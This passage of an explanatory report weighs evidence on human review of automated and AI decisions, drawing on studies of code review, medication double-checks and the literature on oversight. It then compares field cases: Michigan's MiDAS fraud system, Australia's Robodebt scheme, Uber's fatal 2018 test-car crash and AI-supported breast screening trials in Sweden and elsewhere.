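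*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes two studies of how people review AI-written code. Duma and colleagues found that many AI-written changes received no review, and that people often steered the AI agent instead of independently reviewing its code. Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. Both findings can be true if many changes go unreviewed and the reviewed ones need more work.

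The software evidence applies best when an engineer must approve AI-written code before it goes live. It applies less well to hiring or medicine, where a reviewer needs different knowledge and automated tests can rarely reveal a mistake. Most of this evidence also compares more review with less, or many contributors with few. An employer choosing between a designated reviewer and an informal one would need a study in which both had the same skill, time and number of cases.

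### Double checks of medicines

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. The check is *independent* if the second nurse works out the right medicine and dose without knowing the first nurse's answer, and *primed* if the second nurse already knows the answer or works through it with the first. Both nurses sign the chart in either case.

In *Associations between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for about 3,560 of those doses. Nurses did a primed check for more than 90% of them and an independent check for about 1%.

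Where policy required a double check, doses with a primed check did not have significantly lower odds of an error than doses checked by only one nurse. Independent checks were too rare to judge whether they worked better. Compliance with the hospital's procedure was therefore high, but there was no evidence that primed checks, the usual form, prevented errors.

Nurses sometimes double-checked a medicine when the policy did not require it, and the odds of an error were about 29% lower for those doses. These nurses may have been more careful in general, or may have asked for help only when they had a specific doubt to resolve. In either case, a compulsory check is not necessarily better than a voluntary one, although a hospital that relied on voluntary checks would miss errors that nobody suspected.

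A randomised trial found more promising results. Douglass, Elder and colleagues (2018), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, planted two errors in a simulated treatment. Nurses working with a double check detected a wrong dose 33% of the time, compared with 9% for a single check, and a wrong vial 100% of the time, compared with 54%. Because the trial was small, the difference for the wrong dose could be due to chance.

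In *Effectiveness of Double Checking to Reduce Medication Administration Errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to say that double checking reduces errors. Only three studies were of good quality. One found fewer errors with double checks, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. None of the 13 measured whether patients suffered less harm.

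In the medication studies, as in AI oversight, staff make many routine checks for infrequent but serious errors. However, the second nurse is checking a colleague, whom they can question, and often has an agreed correct dose to compare with the label. A recruiter has no such standard for a good applicant, so independent checking may be harder in hiring.

A recruiter who sees the software's score before reading the application resembles the second nurse in a primed check. This is another reason for reviewers to record their own judgement before seeing the score.

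### Objections to relying on a named person

#### The nearest person takes the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, warns that people may blame a human operator for the failure of a system that the operator could barely control. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

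One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Investigators criticised the operators' mistakes, but the operators had misleading information. A control room light went out when the system signalled a valve to close, so they thought the valve had closed when it was actually stuck open. A recruiter whose screen left out half of an applicant's work history would be in a similar position.

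Designating a reviewer can make this worse, because the organisation decides in advance whose name investigators will find. Fear of blame may also discourage the reviewer from disagreeing with the software, since a mistake is easier to defend if the software made it too.

Defenders of naming a reviewer can reply that an organisation should assign blame according to how much control each person had. If the employer names the recruiter, it can also record how many applications the recruiter can properly read in a day, what information they must see and when they may stop the system. If a manager then doubles the workload, the record shows who made that decision. Informal review does not protect anyone from unfair blame either, because investigators may just as easily blame the engineer who last looked at the software.

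This reply works only if reviewers can report unsafe conditions without damaging their careers. Participants in the accountability experiments had to answer for their performance but did not risk their livelihoods, so the results don't support punishing reviewers who miss errors.

#### Oversight can make a bad system acceptable

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot perform the oversight the policies expect of them. Green also argued that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms, because officials can point to the human who is supposed to catch the errors.

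Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would have a democratic chance to review and approve these justifications before the agency could go ahead.

This is a strong objection to treating a reviewer's appointment as proof that a system is safe. The evidence on accountability also supports it, since the participants who read that the law made them responsible did not choose better applicants. The EU's AI Act partly avoids the problem, because promising human review does not remove a system from the high-risk class. But data protection law gives companies a reason to add a person, since some rules apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

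Green's argument does not show that removing the reviewer would make a flawed system safer, because an agency might use the same algorithm with nobody checking it. For an employer, the most useful part of the proposal is that testing comes first. The employer would test whether the recruiter can catch deliberately planted errors, and would let the screening system start rejecting real applicants only if the recruiter can.

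#### Oversight depends on a group

*Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships between people than on one designated person's relationship with a machine. Professionals develop their judgement by talking to colleagues, to the system's developers and to the people their decisions affect. An AI system that sounds certain may lead them to ask for advice less often, and over time they may lose some of the expertise they need to question it.

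At the fictional employer, the recruiter may notice a pattern in the rejections that only the engineer can explain, and an applicant may be the only one who knows that the software misread a date. If the recruiter works through a queue alone, these people may not share what they know.

People who shared a duty did less checking in Cymek's experiments, which seems to conflict with Banks's view. But the partners in the 2016 experiment could not talk to each other, so it tested divided responsibility and not the exchange of knowledge that Banks has in mind. An organisation can gather information from many people and still make one of them responsible for each decision. For example, the recruiter could meet the engineer every Friday before the rejection letters go out and still be the one who must explain why an applicant was turned down.

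Banks makes a theoretical argument and does not establish how much such meetings would reduce harm. The meetings would also take time from a recruiter who has two hours a day for review. Still, a weekly meeting is a low-effort way to turn individual corrections into lasting repairs.

#### The organisation should answer for the system

Some financial regulators doubt that a human in the loop should be the main safeguard. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that maintaining overall accountability matters more.

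There are good reasons to hold a senior executive responsible, rather than the reviewer, in a bank that makes thousands of automated decisions an hour. A reviewer who sees only a handful of them can't control the total risk, and usually can't hire more staff, replace the model or withdraw the product. A senior executive can do all of these things. British rules already require banks to name senior managers who answer for particular parts of the business, so this approach also names a responsible person, but a more senior one.

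The reviewer is still responsible when an executive is too, because the executive will rarely see an individual decision. At the fictional employer, the head of recruitment could be responsible for the number of wrongful rejections and for the time and tools available to prevent them, while the recruiter was responsible for reading each application properly. If seeded-error tests showed that the recruiter was missing half the mistakes, the head of recruitment would have to add staff, improve the software or stop using it.

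## Field cases where the amount of human review differed

Most experiments on accountability and missed errors took place in laboratories, where nobody lost money or fell ill. Four field cases show what happened to real people when an organisation gave some decisions more human review than others, or reduced its existing review. Two concern benefit payments, one a self-driving test car and one breast screening. Only the breast-screening researchers randomly assigned people to different kinds of review. In the other three cases, factors other than the amount of review could explain much of the harm.

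### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify and penalise people who had claimed benefits fraudulently. MiDAS decided some cases without an investigator and passed others to one. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the results of the agency's later review of 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

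| Who made the original finding | Findings re-examined | Share reversed | Number reversed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

A reversal means that the agency withdrew the accusation of fraud. Most of these people had received some benefits they were not entitled to, but had not meant to cheat. In *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, Carr describes people who lost their cars, their homes or part of their wages because of the accusations. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of them.

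The investigators may have done even better than the table suggests, because the agency re-examined only cases that had ended in a penalty, which leaves out everyone the investigators cleared. If 85% of the accusations in both groups were false to begin with, and investigators never cleared a guilty person, they would have had to clear about 86% of the people MiDAS had wrongly accused to bring the false share down to 44%. In experiments, people who had to approve AI agents' actions stopped between 14% and 60% of the bad ones, so the investigators probably cleared fewer than 86%.

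The most likely flaw in this calculation is the assumption that the two groups started out alike, since the agency did not refer cases at random. Investigators may have received the cases with the strongest evidence, in which case fewer of those accusations were false to begin with. If they instead received the most confusing cases, the figures understate how well they did. The table also leaves out 4,955 cases already settled through appeals, which could have come mostly from one group.

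Accounts of MiDAS often give an error rate of 93%, which is higher than either figure in the table. Carr repeats it from a January 2017 newspaper story, published seven months before the agency announced its final results. By that January, the agency had reviewed only the first batch of computer-only cases, at most a little over half of the eventual 40,195, so the 93% almost certainly describes that batch.

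#### The averaging rule

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), explains many of the almost 10,000 false findings that investigators missed. By May 2017, the agency had re-examined 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. Of these reversals, 72% involved wages that the agency had averaged over a whole quarter.

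Suppose a carpenter earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses the job and claims unemployment benefits for the remaining eight weeks. Averaging spreads the wages over all 13 weeks, at $500 a week, so the carpenter appears to have been working while claiming benefits. An investigator who checks the arithmetic will find it correct. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this averaging.

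Reviewers who apply a faulty rule cannot catch the errors it causes, so their detection rate for those errors in the error model described earlier is zero, however many cases they read. Michigan would have needed either weekly wage records or someone with the authority to question the rule. The fictional employer's recruiter would miss the errors caused by a bad rule about gaps in employment if told to apply it too.

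More careful work on individual cases might have prevented some of the other reversals. In 15% of them, the agency got new information by contacting the claimant. In 7.5%, the information arrived after the original decision, and in 5% there had been no overpayment. Together these make up about a quarter of the reversals.

Some of the reversals may be mistakes. The agency withdrew any finding based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and many employers were slow to cooperate. Someone who had worked while claiming benefits could therefore have been cleared for lack of records, so the reversal rates for both the computer's and the investigators' findings are imperfect measures of how many people were innocent.

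In August 2015, Michigan stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone, and trained staff have made these decisions since. The agency has not published a comparable reversal rate for the later decisions, so nobody can tell from its figures how much the change helped.

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt used the same kind of averaging on a far larger scale. Its staff worked under the targets described earlier. A Royal Commission (a formal public inquiry) compared the scheme with the procedure it replaced. The commission's overview appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

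Before Robodebt, software compared tax records with the income that benefit recipients had declared. Officers then reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest differences and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. The officer contacted the recipient and, if the difference remained unexplained, required the employer to provide more detail. Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* specifies that officers asked for the dates on which the person had earned the money. An investigator needs those dates to tell that an average is misleading.

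Under Robodebt, the government aimed to handle most cases online with little or no involvement by officers. Recipients themselves had to explain differences between the income they had reported and their employer's figure, sometimes for wages earned five years earlier. If they did not, the system averaged the employer's figure over fortnights and raised a debt. According to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, by Christmas 2016 the system was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, a number of files that officers had previously taken a year to review.

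The robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. In 2020 the government decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024).

It would be easy to conclude that the loss of human checks caused this harm, but the government changed several other things at the same time:

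- It made averaging routine. Officers had previously used it only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement.
- It moved the burden of proof to recipients, many of whom no longer had their payslips. The department's own website had told people to keep them for only six months.
- It made officers harder to reach. The first letters deliberately left out the compliance division's telephone number, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact.
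- It extended the checks to hundreds of thousands of files with weaker signs of overpayment, so more of the debts were likely to be wrong from the start.

The software also sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, or counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match an employer's name.

A manual version of the scheme in 2015 is the best evidence that adding a person to the process would not have been enough. Staff handled these cases by hand, but like the Michigan investigators, they applied the faulty rule themselves. When a recipient did not respond, they still used the annual tax data to raise a debt.

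The old procedure was safer largely because officers collected information that the tax records lacked. Its slowness would also have limited the damage, even if the officers had been careless. At 20,000 files a year, they would have needed more than 43 years to review the 866,857 possible overpayments that the government first planned to pursue.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government publish the rules behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them, give people a clear way to seek review, and consider a body with the power to audit such systems. It also wanted better ways for frontline staff to give feedback. Neither of its recommendations on automated decisions would require an officer to check every debt. This is sensible when the rule itself is faulty, because one expert who reads the rule can prevent a mistake that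 thousands of case officers would repeat.

### Uber's test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had one operator, where six months earlier it would have had two, and she sat in the driver's seat ready to take over if the system failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains the change. One operator used to watch the road while a second, in the passenger seat, followed the car's path on a laptop and noted anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person. A new tablet had made note-taking simpler, and using one operator per car let the company test more cars.

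The operator in the crash was streaming a television show on a phone. Video from inside the car shows the operator looking down for nearly a third of the trip, including about five of the last six seconds. The safety board calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor supervision of its operators as a contributing factor. It also concluded that removing the second operator had taken away a safeguard and given the remaining operator more to do.

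A second operator might have seen the pedestrian, or might have discouraged the first from watching television on the job. But the second operator's main job also involved looking at a screen, and one crash is not enough to estimate how often a second operator would prevent one. Investigators would need to compare crashes per mile in cars with one operator and cars with two.

The car could also have been safer with the same inattentive operator. Volvo had built it with automatic emergency braking, but Uber's setup switched this off while Uber's own system was driving. That system was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it braked hard in an emergency only if braking could avoid the collision altogether. When Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, the simulated car began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact and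 did not hit the pedestrian.

The operator had most elements of designation: an assigned duty, full authority to take control, and at least three weeks of training that included motorised dummies stepping into the road. But Uber did not regularly check whether its operators were paying attention. Cameras in the cars recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the recordings they did watch showed 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The safety board found no evidence that anyone had looked at recordings of the operator in the crash. The case fits the laboratory finding that people monitor automation better when they expect individual feedback.

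Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two operators in each car and a camera system that alerted both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. It also cut the maximum speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour, restored Volvo's emergency braking and improved the software. Because Uber introduced these changes together, even a perfect safety record afterwards could not show how much the second operator contributed.

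### Breast screening in Sweden

Removing a second reviewer does not always increase harm. In the Swedish MASAI trial, most mammograms went to one radiologist instead of two, and screening found more cancers.

The trial's final analysis included 105,915 women. Half had standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. For the other half, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and scores of 10 went to two, so a radiologist still read every mammogram.

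The final results come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The figures for workload and cancers found at screening come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*.

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists for everyone |
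|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here means the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity means the share of healthy women it cleared. *Interval cancers* are those diagnosed after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years. They are the most important outcome in the table because they include cancers the radiologists missed and tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening.

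There were about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so, as the plausible range runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. It therefore shows that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, but not that it was better. The improvement in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance.

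Some cancers would never have made the woman ill, so finding more of them is not always a benefit. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive. They found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, which are the most likely to be harmless. The trial has not shown whether fewer women die.

#### What the trial tested

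Radiologists did about 44% less reading in the AI group, but the trial does not show that one radiologist is as good as two, because it tested several changes together against ordinary double reading. The AI system determined how many people read each mammogram, and radiologists could see its risk score. For scores of 8 to 10, it also marked suspicious areas after they had read the image without the marks. The researchers told them to call back women in the riskiest 1% unless the alarm was obviously false.

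A rough calculation suggests that AI support more than made up for having fewer radiologists read the scans. Lång and colleagues cite earlier research in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, using one radiologist instead of two for all 53,043 women would miss about 23 cancers. Instead, radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the other group. To separate the effect of AI support from that of fewer readers, researchers would need to add a group with two radiologists and AI support, and another with one radiologist and no AI.

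The standard screening may also have been a fairly weak form of double reading. In this part of Sweden, the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment, much like the second nurse in a primed medicine check. Two radiologists judging separately might have missed fewer cancers, so the result may not apply to countries where radiologists read the scans independently.

#### Why one reader was enough for most women

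The AI system ranked risk very well. In the safety analysis of the first 80,000 women, about 7% of the AI group had a score of 10, and these women had 208 of the 244 cancers that screening found in the group. Screening found six cancers among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7. A second radiologist would have had to read thousands of those mammograms for a chance of finding one more cancer.

This is the best field evidence for matching the amount of review to the risk of each case. However, this approach depends on a tested risk ranking. The researchers could compare the scores with biopsies and a cancer registry, but an employer has no such record for rejected applicants.

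The radiologists were also unusually experienced. Fourteen of the 16 had more than five years' experience of breast imaging, and only those with more than two years could read alone. They all worked at one hospital, with one AI system and one make of mammography machine. Lång and colleagues warn that readers could come to rely too heavily on the AI as they learn that it is usually right.

### Other breast-screening programmes

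Results from other countries also suggest that AI support itself helps radiologists find cancers, though none of these comparisons was randomised. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, radiologists in Denmark's programme found 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI, up from 7.0, while doing a third less reading and raising fewer false alarms. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without.

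The German result is useful for interpreting MASAI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that Germany's programme requires two independent radiologists. If detection rises even with both radiologists in place, much of the gain in Sweden probably came from the AI's help rather than the change in the number of readers. But the women or radiologists in the two German groups may have differed in ways that also affected detection.

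The ScreenTrustCAD study kept two radiologists and added AI as an independent third reader. The radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results, and a high enough AI score sent the case to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had noticed anything. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement did better than conventional reading. Unlike MASAI's arrangement, it keeps the radiologists' judgements independent of the AI, but it does not reduce their reading workload.

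The saving may matter less than it appears. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, estimated the effect of replacing one of the two readers with AI throughout Norway's programme. Reading would take half as long, but it makes up only 9% of the radiologists' total work, so they would save just 4.5% of their time. If the AI also raised the share of women called back for further tests from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra appointments would take more time than the AI had saved. In MASAI, the number of women called back rose only slightly, from 1,027 to 1,110.

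### How far each case supports a conclusion

The last column of this table rates the evidence on one narrow question: whether the difference in human review caused the difference in harm.

| Case | Contrast in review | Outcome | Strength of inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2013–2015 | Computer alone, or computer and then an investigator | The agency later reversed 85% and 44% of fraud findings | Limited: the gap is large, but referral was not random |
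| Robodebt | Officers who checked dates with employers, then a mostly automated process | A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts | Weak: the rule, the burden of proof and the number of cases also changed |
| Uber, 2018 | Two operators, then one | One death after the change | Very weak: a single crash, with emergency braking switched off |
| MASAI | Two radiologists for everyone, or one for most women with AI support | 1.76 and 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women | Strong for the whole package, weak for the number of readers alone |
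| Danish screening | Ordinary reading, then a third less reading with AI support | Detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings | Limited: not randomised, and AI support changed too |
| German screening | Double reading with or without AI support | 6.7 and 5.7 cancers found per 1,000 women | Weak on human review: the comparison mainly concerns AI support |
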